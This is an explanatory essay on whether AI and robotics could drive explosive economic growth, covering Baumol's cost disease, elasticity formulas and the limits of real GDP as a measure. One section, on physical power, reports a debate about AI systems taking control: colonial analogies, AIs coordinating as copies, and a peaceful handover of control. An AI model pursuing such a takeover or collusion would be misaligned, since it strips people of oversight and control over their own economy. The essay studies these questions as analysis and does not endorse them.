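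Patel asked how a single country could take off while the others held back, if AI works best when it can draw on the whole world's supply chains. Besiroglu answered that countries can trade without sharing rules, as the United States and China do. Patel then asked what would happen if the United States imposed an embargo on a fast-growing Emirates. Besiroglu agreed that this was possible, but thought that evidence alarming enough to prompt an embargo would also give other countries a reason to copy the Emirates' policies.

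Erdil said that a few fairly large countries with enough land could grow without outside supply chains, although they would start from a lower base and find it more difficult. He said the United States alone would be enough for explosive growth. So he does think a separate fast economy is possible if it is about the size of a large country, much as the commenter on the Australian outback argued.

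### If the law allowed only the desert

Regulation could also directly confine rapid growth to a separate robot economy. If governments banned AI from hospitals, schools and roads but let companies do as they liked on empty land, that might be the only kind of growth possible, however inefficient.

Erdil thinks people who expect the rest of the economy to stay the same are generalising from the wrong cases. Governments have restricted housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, but none of these would have been worth nearly as much as automating most work. Besiroglu added that broad automation could win deep public support, because many Americans own homes or have retirement savings that would rise in value, and he expects wages to stay high for a while.

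In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu judged it unlikely that regulation would block explosive growth. They see AI as more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite efforts to control them, than nuclear energy, which countries could give up because they had coal and gas. They also cite England's bans on the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually repealed the bans.

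Barnett and colleagues generalized this in 2025, arguing that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They accept human cloning as a real exception but say its benefits would take many decades to appear. They founded a company that sells automation, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, objects in a reply that people can steer technology by developing some kinds before others.

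The historical cases mostly concern whether a country can do without a technology altogether. Patel's desert requires only rules about where people may use it and for what purposes. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and the 2023 review lists a ban on unsupervised AI in courtrooms and hospitals as one possible rule. A country that insisted on human nurses would lose far less than one that gave up AI entirely, so it would be under less pressure to drop the rule.

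The nuclear comparison may fit the desert scenario better than Erdil and Besiroglu intended. The United States built nuclear weapons at isolated sites and later regulated civilian power stations strictly. It could similarly allow robot factories in special zones and tightly limit AI everywhere else. Erdil told Patel that a 10% to 20% chance of effective worldwide regulation would not be unreasonable. The chance that several countries protect particular professions seems considerably higher, and this might be enough to leave large parts of the economy growing slowly.

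### Physical power

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, cares about a robot economy for a different reason. According to Patel, he thinks the important question for human control is when machines will hold more physical power than people. Machines might reach that point while still ordering parts from human firms, so it would matter little whether their factories were in a desert or in Detroit.

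Patel illustrated this with colonial history. The Spanish relied on local workers to mine silver in the Americas, and the East India Company had few British employees compared with the number of Indians around them. Both took control of the existing economy while depending heavily on it.

Erdil questioned why anyone would imagine a separate AI economy. He suspected that the idea comes from expecting AI to become superintelligent through software research alone, which he considered unlikely. He accepted that AI will eventually do most of the work, and that AI systems could probably take over if they agreed to, but he argued that they would have little incentive. He compared this to the United States, which could easily invade Guatemala but has little to gain from it. AI systems that grew up inside the human economy would rely on its laws and norms to deal with one another, so breaking these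 to rob people would also hurt them. If AI systems already earned nearly all the income, they would also gain little from taking the rest.

Patel replied that the East India Company could also have gone on trading. He added that AIs may be copies of one another, which would make it easier for them to cooperate with each other than with people. Erdil doubted that AIs would act as a group any more than young people do, and thought the AIs of the time gave little reason to expect this. Besiroglu argued that war is wasteful and the two sides would do better to negotiate. Patel pointed out that a hopelessly weaker side might negotiate away its control. Besiroglu found such a peaceful transfer much less worrying, since people could still benefit from a far larger economy.

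Both sides have restated their positions since. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that AIs will pass through many stages between powerless and unstoppable, so people will have time to notice problems and correct them. They place Microsoft in the middle today, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer the world. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that whoever controls all the AIs will not need humans. He said that if a handful of companies each run a few models in a million copies, about ten minds will decide almost everything.

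His point bears on Erdil's comparison with young people, who don't share an employer or a mind. In an economy with thousands of independently developed AIs, contracts and competition might restrain any one of them, much as they restrain companies. With only ten AIs, trade with humans would offer less protection, because the same few AIs would be on the other side of nearly every deal.

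## The case that slow industries hold back the total

Erdil and Besiroglu expect output to grow explosively once AI can do most kinds of work, but many economists expect much less growth. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) cites economists' forecasts that output will be 4% higher by 2040. Coey traces the disagreement largely to Jones's "weak links", the slow parts of the economy that limit total output.

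By this argument, the robot factories in Patel's desert could multiply a hundredfold every year, as he imagined, and the economy as a whole might still hardly grow, because people would value each additional robot-made product less and less.

### Baumol's cost disease

The argument goes back to 1967, when the American economist William Baumol described an economy in which output per worker keeps rising in some industries and hardly changes in others.

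Suppose a town has 100 workers. Half sew shirts and half cut hair, each producing one shirt or one haircut an hour, and the townspeople want shirts and haircuts in equal numbers. Then new machines let each shirt maker produce ten times as much. The town now needs only nine people to sew, so the other 91 can cut hair, and it gets about 90 of each product an hour instead of 50. If the machines let each shirt maker produce 100 times the original amount, one person would sew, 99 would cut hair, and the town would get 99 of each. No improvement in sewing can take the town past 100 haircuts an hour, which is double the original number.

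Prices change as well. Barbers have to earn about as much as shirt makers, or they would leave to sew shirts. So a haircut comes to cost as much as ten shirts, and later as much as 100. Haircuts take half of all spending at first, then 91%, then 99%. This is the cost disease. As spending shifts to haircuts, the fast-improving shirt industry makes up less of the economy, and the town's growth rate falls towards the growth rate of haircuts.

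Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, see the same pattern in farming and manufacturing, whose shares of GDP have often fallen as their productivity rose. They conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, people make each of many goods until a firm automates it, after which machines make it. Buyers don't readily replace one good with another. Each newly automated good raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. But machines also keep accumulating, which makes the goods already automated cheaper. Buyers don't want much more of those goods, so the share of spending that goes to them falls.

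If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining goods each year, the economy in this model can grow steadily without ever exploding. In one example, workers still earn around two-thirds of all income in the long run, although they make only a tiny and shrinking fraction of the goods. Machine owners keep the other third only because firms keep automating more goods. Goods that were already automated in 1990, for example, earn a smaller share of income every year after that. A desert robot economy that kept making the same products would lose share in the same way.

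The town gained from better sewing machines because shirt makers became barbers. With growth in the desert, nobody would change jobs if everyone outside it carried on as before. The number of haircuts would stay at 50, and townspeople who want equal numbers of shirts and haircuts would have no use for a 51st shirt.

### Patel's desert in a formula

Few people are that rigid about what they buy. Economists measure their flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. If a good becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else and people buy 2% more of it relative to everything else, the elasticity is 2. A good that gets cheaper takes a larger share of spending if the elasticity is above 1 and a smaller share if it is below 1.

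Suppose that robot-made goods start at 1% of spending, that the robot sector's output grows 101-fold in a year (which is growth of 10,000%), and that the rest of the economy stands still. If the elasticity is the same at all quantities, total output is multiplied by

T = (1 − s + s·m^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here s is the sector's starting share of spending, m is the multiple by which its output grows, and σ is the elasticity. The sector's new share is s·m^r divided by (1 − s + s·m^r).

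With an elasticity of 2, r is one half. The square root of 101 is about 10.05, so the bracket is 0.99 + 0.1005, or 1.0905. Squaring that gives 1.189, so the total has risen 19%. The sector's share is 0.1005/1.0905, or about 9%. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula divides by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the total approaches m^s, which is 101^0.01, or 1.047.

In the first row of the table, relative prices never change because buyers see robot-made goods as perfect substitutes for everything else.

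| Elasticity | Relative price of robot goods after one year | Total after one year (start = 1) | Sector's share after one year | Total after two years | Sector's share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unchanged | 2.0 | 50% | 103 | 99% |
| 2 | 1/10 | 1.19 | 9% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1/101 | 1.047 | 1% | 1.10 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1/10,201 | 1.010 | 0.01% | 1.010 | 0.0001% |

The first and last rows have the same factories, growing at the same speed, and the same number of robots. After two years, those factories make up nearly the whole economy in one row and account for a millionth of its spending in the other.

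If the elasticity is above 1, the robot sector eventually makes up most of the total, however small it was at first. At 1.5, for example, the total grows 11% in the first year and 58% in the second. At exactly 1, the sector adds 4.7% a year to the total for as long as it keeps growing. Below 1, its contribution to growth soon falls toward zero.

The formula describes what output is worth to buyers. Real GDP tracks that value only if statisticians update their weights often enough. The formula also fits less well if the robot sector uses most of its output to build more robots.

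### Two routes to the same ceiling

In the last row of the table, r is −1, so the formula becomes

T = 1/(1 − s + s/m)

As the sector's output grows, s/m shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 1/(1 − s), where s is the sector's starting share of spending. For a sector that starts at 1% of spending, this limit is 1/0.99, so the total can never rise by more than about 1%. The estimate of 2% extra GDP from automating all software comes from the same formula.

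The ceiling therefore depends on an elasticity of one half. A general version comes from two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. If output of some tasks becomes unlimited and the others stay as they were, total output rises to

(1/(1 − X))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its old level. They apply this to AI that does half of all human work, namely the cognitive half, which accounts for about a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by just under a fifth. With 0.5 it rises by half, and with 0.75 it more than triples. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from Jones's latest article, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises only 19%. The formula gives that result for an elasticity of 0.2. At 0.5, GDP would double.

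The expression 1/(1 − X) also applies in a different situation, where production needs every task in fixed proportions but workers can move between tasks. Once machines do a share X of the tasks, all the workers can move to the remaining 1 − X, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − X) times as many workers. This was the case in the town, where half the work was sewing, so output could double. Binder's twentyfold figure rests on the same reasoning.

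In Jones and Tonetti's model, both effects can occur together. If people start out doing every task and are equally good at all of them, letting workers move multiplies the gain by another 1/(1 − X). The table shows how high output can go when machines do 95% of the tasks in unlimited quantities.

| Elasticity between tasks | Other tasks stay as they were | Freed workers move to the other tasks |
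|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No gain | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

People who agree about which tasks AI will automate, and even about the elasticity, could thus expect either modest or enormous gains, depending on whether they think workers can switch jobs. Like Binder's figure, the last column is an upper limit.

Patel's desert belongs in the middle column because the rest of the economy stays the same by assumption. If the robots' products freed workers from factories and farms, the total could rise much further, but ordinary industries would change as they hired those workers.

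### What automation has done since 1950

Economists often illustrate weak links with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. Perfecting every other part would not have saved it. Jones gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

He also points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, but none of them raised the long-run rate. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them.

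Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. In their model, production requires many tasks, and plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. A person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Firms switch to a machine when it costs the same as the worker, so automating a task brings no gain at first. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

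They estimate that in US private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They then calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Productivity here means the part of output that the amount of labour and equipment doesn't explain. It actually grew 1.2% a year, multiplying by 2.4 over the period. Without further automation, it would have risen by about 12% at most.

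This imaginary economy is much like the desert and its surroundings. Machines keep improving at a fixed list of tasks, people do everything else much as before, and total output hardly grows. By 2023, the share of income going to machines and other capital falls to almost nothing, whereas the actual share that year was 42%.

The 87% loss depends heavily on an assumed elasticity of 0.3. It would be 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and 134% with 0.5. Jones and Tonetti reported 134% in January 2026, when they still assumed 0.5. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen, which would require people to have become worse at their work or firms to have allocated resources increasingly badly. That makes 0.5 look too high, if the rest of the calculation is sound.

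The measure of automation is another weakness. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each period. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation had actually been half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which is too small to support a large loss. The direction of the result is plausible, but the number deserves little weight.

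### Two simulated futures

In their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti let machines take over research as well as production. Better machines then lead to more ideas, which lead to better machines, and growth accelerates for at least 50 years. How fast it accelerates depends on which part of the past is the better guide to the future.

If machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is impossible, so that date is better understood as the point where the model stops being useful.

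Growth is somewhat faster in a later version. Jones showed slides in May 2026 in which growth climbs to 13% in the fast scenario. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives 2040 as the date for that level.

Jones and Tonetti also vary the fraction of tasks that machines can never do. If that fraction is 3%, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. Growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task. In the slow scenario, however, the two paths would be indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

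They also examine a middle case, in which people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth then explodes if a number Φ is above 1, where approximately

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ))/g

If people improve at their tasks at a rate (h) of 0.5%, firms automate 1.7% of human tasks each year (x), output initially grows at 3% (g), and the elasticity is 0.3, then Φ is about 1, or 0.95 in the full calculation. Growth would then settle at 19% a year in the very long run, although the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly. With the computer industry's automation rate of 4%, Φ is about 2.

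Raising the elasticity to 0.5 would lift the first figure from 1 to 1.3, so even the slow scenario would end in explosive growth. This matches the January version, in which growth eventually reached at least 5% a year in every scenario. But output in 2060 was still only 19% above its old path. The elasticity matters a great deal in the long run but less over the next few decades.

None of these simulations includes a separate robot sector. The same tasks go into everything the economy produces, and people invest a fixed 20% of output. If machines did all the work in a sector, it would have no human weak links, so nothing in the model rules out fast growth there. Weak links in the rest of the economy would limit how much that sector's output added to the total.

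### Which industry, what share and what elasticity?

Besiroglu asks critics to put a number on the slowdown. To do that, they need to identify an industry that AI can't speed up, its share of the economy, and how poorly other things replace it. The industry is hard to identify if AI can do any job, but in the desert case it is everything outside the desert, which starts with 99% of spending in the worked example. The remaining uncertainty is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other things can replace what the slow industry produces.

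Carl Shulman answered the Baumol argument in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He thinks many of the proposed bottlenecks depend on the unstated assumption that AI will fall short of human ability. Some critics say that a company with unlimited research would still need marketing, management and entrepreneurs. But people learn those jobs, so an AI that can learn whatever people can learn would do them too.

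Shulman expects robots to become dexterous, while others assume they never will. He thinks the economy could expand enormously even before robots are dexterous, with AI doing the thinking and human workers doing physical work under its direction. Growth would slow only once every worker was doing that.

Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep calming dementia patients at night, rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergarten classes, negotiating delicate deals and playing professional sports for at least several decades. Shulman disputes a similar example, the nanny. A robot nanny could be available day and night, draw on experience with millions of children, and cost almost nothing. A human nanny who earned as much as the parents would cost them an hour's pay for every hour of care. He doubts that many parents would pay that for worse care.

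Professional sport is harder to dismiss, since many fans want to watch people compete. But it accounts for only a small share of spending. If such activities made up 1% of the economy and stayed fixed while output of everything else became unlimited, the total could still grow up to a hundredfold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

Shulman argues that the cost disease has already happened once, with farming. Farming used to be the overwhelming majority of the economy and is now a small part of it, as Baumol's reasoning would predict, yet the world is hundreds of times richer. He concludes that automating most of today's economy should bring huge gains again. He also cites Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review, in which they tried various elasticities and shares. He reads it as showing that only implausible assumptions about what people want would keep GDP from rising by some orders of magnitude.

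This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AI could take over most jobs and leave GDP roughly where it was, but it is a much weaker defence of the idea that a robot economy in the desert could grow thousands of percent a year while the rest of the economy stays the same. Better farming made the world rich partly because people left the land for other industries, which then improved as well. If farms had become a thousand times more productive while other industries stayed the same, the gains would have tapered off once people had plenty to eat.

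Bayesian Investor argues instead that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links aren't human labour. The post predicts robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. One reason is METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, a trend the post expects to carry over to physical work. A few jobs, perhaps dementia care or sport, might still need people, but industry could keep expanding without those jobs, and energy would be a more likely limit.

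That is a good answer to how fast industry can grow, but it doesn't settle what happens to GDP, because households might keep spending most of their money on things that industry doesn't make. Some of those things have little to do with labour. Land is one example, and Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more of it.

### How far the estimates reach

The best evidence on this kind of elasticity comes from studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey with a mean estimate of 0.3, and two recent studies that found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Their January version cited the same survey for typical estimates of about 0.5, so the evidence is less tidy than it looks, but all of these estimates are below 1. Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also automate more tasks when wages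 rise. This makes workers look easier to replace than they are within a fixed set of tasks.

If an elasticity of 0.3 applied to the desert example, the total could never rise by more than about 0.4%. But the studies didn't measure the elasticity that example needs, how readily people would give up restaurant meals, haircuts and housing for more of whatever robots make. The declining shares of farming and manufacturing, and the falling share of income that goes to computers, suggest that this elasticity is also below 1. Part of farming's decline, though, happened because people spend a smaller fraction of their income on food as they get richer, even if its price doesn't change.

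The desert is also far outside past experience. Its robot sector would outgrow everything else 101-fold in one year, whereas machines would take almost 130 years to pull that far ahead of people at the pace Jones and Tonetti estimate for private business. There is little reason to expect buyers to respond to the hundredth doubling of a product's supply as they did to the first, even though using one elasticity for the whole range simplifies the mathematics.

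The true elasticity could be lower than the estimates. A household that already has all the appliances it can use might not take another even for free, and a year gives people little time to change their habits or move to larger homes. The elasticity could also be higher, because people tend to find new uses for things that become extremely cheap.

Besiroglu expects most of the growth from AI to come from new products, but Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks. Every task is essential, so adding another could easily lower output. Jones and Tonetti instead treat an invention as a better way of doing something people have always done, as when a tractor replaces an ox and plough. They also tried a version with new products and found that many of its predictions were the same, but they left a fuller treatment to future research.

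Robots that could do ordinary work would make the largest difference. Jones and Tonetti assume that a machine can completely replace a person at a given task, and that only different tasks are poor substitutes for one another. A robot could therefore cook dinner, even though diners may not want a second robot in place of dinner. If robots from the desert could staff kitchens, barbershops and hospitals, and customers and regulators accepted them, the slow 99% of the economy could start growing too. The total would then rise a great deal, but this would no longer be Patel's example, in which restaurants stay the same.

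## The case that real GDP cannot answer the question

How much a robot sector would add to total output depends on how output is measured. In dollars, the total is definite, because spending on robots can be added to spending on haircuts. To measure real growth, statisticians have to combine the numbers of robots, haircuts and restaurant meals into a single quantity, and they have several ways of doing it. These methods give similar answers in an ordinary year, but with a sector growing 10,000% a year, they can give anything from 1% to 100% growth for the same economy.

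Better statistics could largely solve that problem, but Trammell argues that a deeper one would remain, because real GDP depends on the order in which things happen, and an invention that makes everyone better off can lower real GDP.

### Apples, oranges and old prices

BEA's *Estimating Methods*, a chapter of the bureau's handbook, uses fruit to illustrate the basic difficulty, which is that measured growth depends on which year's prices are used. In the first year, people buy 10 apples at 20 cents each and 30 oranges at 10 cents. In the second, they buy 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents. At first-year prices, the fruit is worth $5 and then $6, so output has grown 20%. At second-year prices, it is worth $8.50 and then $9, so output has grown only 6%.

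Growth usually comes out higher at old prices, because people buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap, and those goods count for more at old prices. According to the United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity* (2025), a draft chapter of the international standard for national accounts, neither result is better. The usual compromise is Irving Fisher's formula, which multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root. For the fruit, this gives √(1.2 × 1.059) ≈ 1.127, or growth of 12.7%.

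Until 1996, the United States valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. This worked badly once computers were getting cheaper very quickly. In *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (2000), Karl Whelan, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, calculated US growth in 1998 with different base years. Growth was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. The computers of 1998 would have been worth an enormous amount at 1970 prices, but nobody would have bought so many of them at those prices.

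Fixed prices distorted earlier years too. Landefeld and Parker, in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, point out that the fall in output after the Second World War looked much too large because BEA was valuing 1940s weapons at the higher prices of a later period. BEA also had to revise its past growth figures for the United States whenever it moved the base year forward, about every five years.

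BEA now compares each year only with the year before. If q₀ and q₁ are the quantities of each good in the earlier and later year, and p₀ and p₁ are its prices, output grows by the factor

√[(Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀)]

where Σ means adding up over all goods. BEA then multiplies the yearly factors together like links in a chain. When prices change only a little from one year to the next, the result is very close to the average weighted by spending shares.

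### One desert, six answers

A robot sector could cause decades' worth of price changes in a single year, so even neighbouring years might be too different to compare. In the earlier case, the output of robot-made goods grows 101-fold in a year and their price falls to 1/101 of what it was, so they keep 1% of spending.

At the old prices, total output rises from $100 to $200, because the robot goods are now worth $101. At the new prices, the first year's robot goods would have been worth a cent, so the total rises from $99.01 to $100, or 1%. The Fisher formula gives √(2 × 1.01) ≈ 1.42, or growth of 42%. With continuously updated weights, growth is the 4.7% calculated earlier for an elasticity of substitution of 1.

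| Prices used as weights | Total after one year (start = 1) | Total after three years |
|---|---|---|
| First-year prices throughout | 2.00 | 10,304 |
| Previous year's prices, chained | 2.00 | 8.0 |
| Fisher formula, yearly | 1.42 | 2.9 |
| Fisher formula, quarterly | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Continuously updated | 1.047 | 1.15 |
| Final-year prices throughout | 1.01 | 1.01 |

All six rows describe the same factories and shops, but depending on the row, after three years the desert has either made the economy ten thousand times larger or added 1% to it.

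The continuous figure is arguably the most accurate in this example, since it matches what the goods are worth to people who always spend 1% of their money on them. But no statistical office calculates growth continuously. BEA calculates quarterly growth from neighbouring quarters and later adjusts the results to fit its yearly figures. If the desert kept growing at this pace, BEA might first report annual growth of about 6% and then revise it to 42%, even though its count of robots had not changed. Another country with an identical desert might report 100%, because guidance published by the IMF accepts chains based on the previous year's prices as an alternative to Fisher's formula. Landefeld and Parker warn that such chains remain biased when prices move sharply, as in an energy crisis.

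The yearly Fisher figure also depends little on how much people want robot goods. It rises only from 41% to 48% when the elasticity rises from 0.5 to 2, while the value of the desert's first year to buyers rises from the equivalent of 1% more output to 19% more.

Subtracting the robot sector's real output from real GDP can also give the wrong growth rate for the rest of the economy, because the real outputs of different sectors don't add up to real GDP under chain-weighting. Whelan gives an example using computers. The US economy grew 3.8% a year from 1996 to 1998, but subtracting real computer output from real GDP makes the rest of the economy appear to have grown only 2.1% a year, which is too low.

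The same mistake would produce a very large error in the desert. With the yearly Fisher formula, an economy that started at $100 has a real GDP of $142 after a year, and the robot sector alone has a real output of $101. Subtracting leaves $41 for shops, schools and everything else, even though their output is still $99. BEA advises people to judge a sector's importance by its share of current spending, which for the robot sector is still 1%.

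### When a total makes sense

A statistical office could solve much of this by collecting prices every week. Trammell treats infrequent measurement as a technical problem that economists know how to fix in principle, like the omission of home cooking and free software. His main objection would still apply if all these problems were fixed.

Real consumption behaves like a proper quantity if everyone has the same preferences and people spend the same fraction of their money on each good however rich they are. Economists call preferences of the second kind homothetic. It is then possible to give every basket of goods a score, U, that doubles whenever the basket doubles. Shoppers adjust their purchases until the prices of any two goods are in the same ratio as the amounts that one more unit of each would add to U. Each good's share of spending therefore equals the percentage by which U rises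 when that good's quantity rises 1%, divided by 1%. If w is a good's share of spending and g is its growth rate,

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … = growth rate of U

The left-hand side is chain-weighted growth. U depends only on what people consume now, so it makes no difference which good grew first.

Real people don't meet these conditions. A starving person spends nearly all their money on food, while Elon Musk spends almost none of his on basic calories. People with the same income also want different things.

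Suppose a country has robot enthusiasts who spend 5% of their money on robot goods, while everyone else spends 1%. If everyone else holds nearly all the money while the desert's robot output grows 101-fold, real output rises about 4.7%, even with continuously updated weights. If the enthusiasts instead gain nearly all the money just before the boom and lose it just after, robot goods have a weight of 5% during the boom, and real output rises 26%. Both cases end with the same robot output, the same shops and the same people holding the money.

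In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined a second United States that is identical to the real one in 1950 and again in 2025. In between, things happen in a different order, with the iPhone appearing in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Unless people's preferences are identical, homothetic and unchanging, he said, the right order of events could produce any figure for real GDP growth, even with perfect measurement. He concluded that real GDP "is not a quantity". His interviewer, Anson Ho, replied that physicists call work a quantity even though it depends on the path an object takes.

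Ho is right about the word. But a measure that depends on the path the economy took can only summarise that path. We can't use it to determine how large the economy is after a robot boom.

### Food and string quartets

Trammell thinks new goods are the most important way growth and prosperity can diverge. In his example, an economy produces only food, and both food production and real GDP grow 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. After a short start-up period, the number of performances grows 1% a year, while food production keeps growing 5% a year.

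People can get only so much enjoyment from either good in a day. In a simple version of Trammell's formula, a quantity c of a good provides enjoyment of

u(c) = m − 1/(c + 1/m)

where m is the most that the good can ever provide. With nothing to eat or hear, u is zero. With a great deal, it approaches m. Another unit adds 1/(c + 1/m)², so once people have plenty of something, doubling it cuts the value of one more unit to about a quarter and total spending on it, relative to other things, to about half.

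Food production grows about 4 percentage points a year faster than quartet production. Once both are plentiful, the ratio of food spending to quartet spending therefore halves roughly every 18 years. Nearly all spending eventually goes to quartets, and real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Everyone is better off than without the invention, since they have just as much food and can also listen to music.

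The gap in measured output can grow without limit. An economy growing 5% a year becomes 131 times larger in a century, while one growing 1% a year becomes 2.7 times larger. The actual difference after a century would be smaller, because growth slows gradually, but it would keep widening.

If people later stopped playing quartets, real GDP would fall further. They would have the same amount of food as if nobody had ever played quartets, but real GDP would be lower.

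Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, present this as a case of Baumol's cost disease. The arithmetic is the same, but here the slow good is new. Machines could make every existing product in enormous quantities and still slow measured growth by inventing something that is hard to expand at first. Shulman's answer to the usual version, that AI will eventually learn every job and leave no slow industries, therefore doesn't work here.

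Trammell gives two reasons to expect the output of new goods to grow slowly. This isn't obvious, since semiconductors are newer than concerts and their output has grown far faster. The first reason is that if a fixed number of researchers spread their efforts over more goods, each good improves more slowly. Productivity that would rise 5% a year with one good would rise only 1% a year with five. The second is that if producers learn mainly by producing, they may learn slowly while a product is still expensive and they make little of it. Robots could weaken the first reason by adding researchers as fast as they add products.

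New goods also complicate the 10,000% figure in Patel's desert. If the robot sector ends the year with 101 times as many mines, power stations and robots of exactly the same kinds, it has grown 10,000% at any set of prices. But a sector that can do research would probably also build machines that did not exist a year earlier. Someone would then have to decide how many old robots a new one is worth, so the sector's own growth rate would also depend on the weights.

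### Goods that become free one after another

In a more extreme model, every good eventually becomes free while measured growth never changes. Trammell compares it to books. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are free, so hardly anybody spends money on more of them. Readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

The model contains an endless sequence of goods that become free one after another. Productivity in making each good accelerates until, on a certain date, it becomes infinite and the good is free. Each good can provide only limited enjoyment, so people take all they want of the free goods and spend their money on those that will become free next. Goods that are more than one period away from becoming free are too expensive for anyone to buy.

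A good's share of spending starts at zero, peaks a little over a third of a period before the good becomes free, and then falls back to zero. Its output grows fastest when the good is brand new or nearly free, and slowest when people spend the most on it. These two patterns offset each other exactly, so a good's share of spending multiplied by its growth rate is the same for every good people are buying. Real GDP therefore grows at a constant 400% per period. If a period lasts 200 years, that is 2% a year.

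Trammell tentatively suggests something like this helps to explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. He cites the economist James Bessen, who found that several important products took a rising share of the economy as they became more abundant, then a falling share once people had nearly enough of them. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2025) also tries to explain steady GDP growth with a constant number of new goods per period, instead of an exponential increase in quantity, quality or variety.

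This evidence is still thin. When Ho asked how well anyone had measured the rise and fall in spending shares, Trammell mentioned Bessen's paper and said he should look into it more quantitatively. He told Epoch AI that it would be "pretty weird" if the effect held growth near today's rate indefinitely after full automation. He finds it more believable that measured growth could stay fairly low for a while, even as the world began to look remarkably different.

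Few people worry about any of this, partly because GDP has been a useful guide in most comparisons that economists make. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) combined consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into a measure of welfare for many countries. They found it highly correlated with GDP per person, although the two sometimes differed by a lot. GDP also tends to fall in bad years and to rise over the centuries as people gain more and better goods.

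Trammell accepts all of this, but none of these comparisons is between two possible futures. He imagines a world where the first good grows 5% a year, the second 2.5%, the third 1.7% and so on. The more goods people invent, the better off they are and the slower real GDP grows. Richer countries in that world would still have higher GDP, and GDP would rise over time, but a person choosing between two paths for technology would do best to pick the one with slower growth.

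### Trammell's odds

Trammell still thinks that if robots can make everything, including more robots, growth six or seven orders of magnitude faster than today's is a natural central case, based on how quickly some animals reproduce. Machines working a hundred times as fast as people might also make in ten years the inventions people would have made in the next thousand. But some research has to happen in sequence, and the machines might invent different things.

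His estimates have two parts. He gives about a 1 in 3 chance that some good in fixed supply permanently holds back GDP growth before it reaches more than ten times today's rate. The good might be a natural resource, beaches, historical artefacts, uncrowded roads and flight paths, some part of governance, or human contact. In the other two-thirds of cases, he puts a quarter of the probability on growth peaking no higher than that anyway. Together,

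1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

So he gives even odds that growth never exceeds about ten times today's rate, or roughly 30% a year if the world economy now grows about 3%. He was a little more confident of fast growth in the earlier interview with Epoch AI, where he said that growth would more likely than not become ten times faster than today's within 50 years.

These numbers are one economist's judgement, and he says little supports them. If everything becomes automated, the middle half of his estimates for peak growth runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. He notes that after 25 years of 30% annual growth, measured output would be about a thousand times larger, and nobody knows what people that rich would want to buy.

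Some goods in fixed supply slow real GDP growth only because people pay for them. If a government banned renting beaches and selling historical artefacts, spending would shift to goods that robots can multiply, and Trammell expects GDP would then explode. Yet the ban would make people worse off and would not make the robots any more productive.

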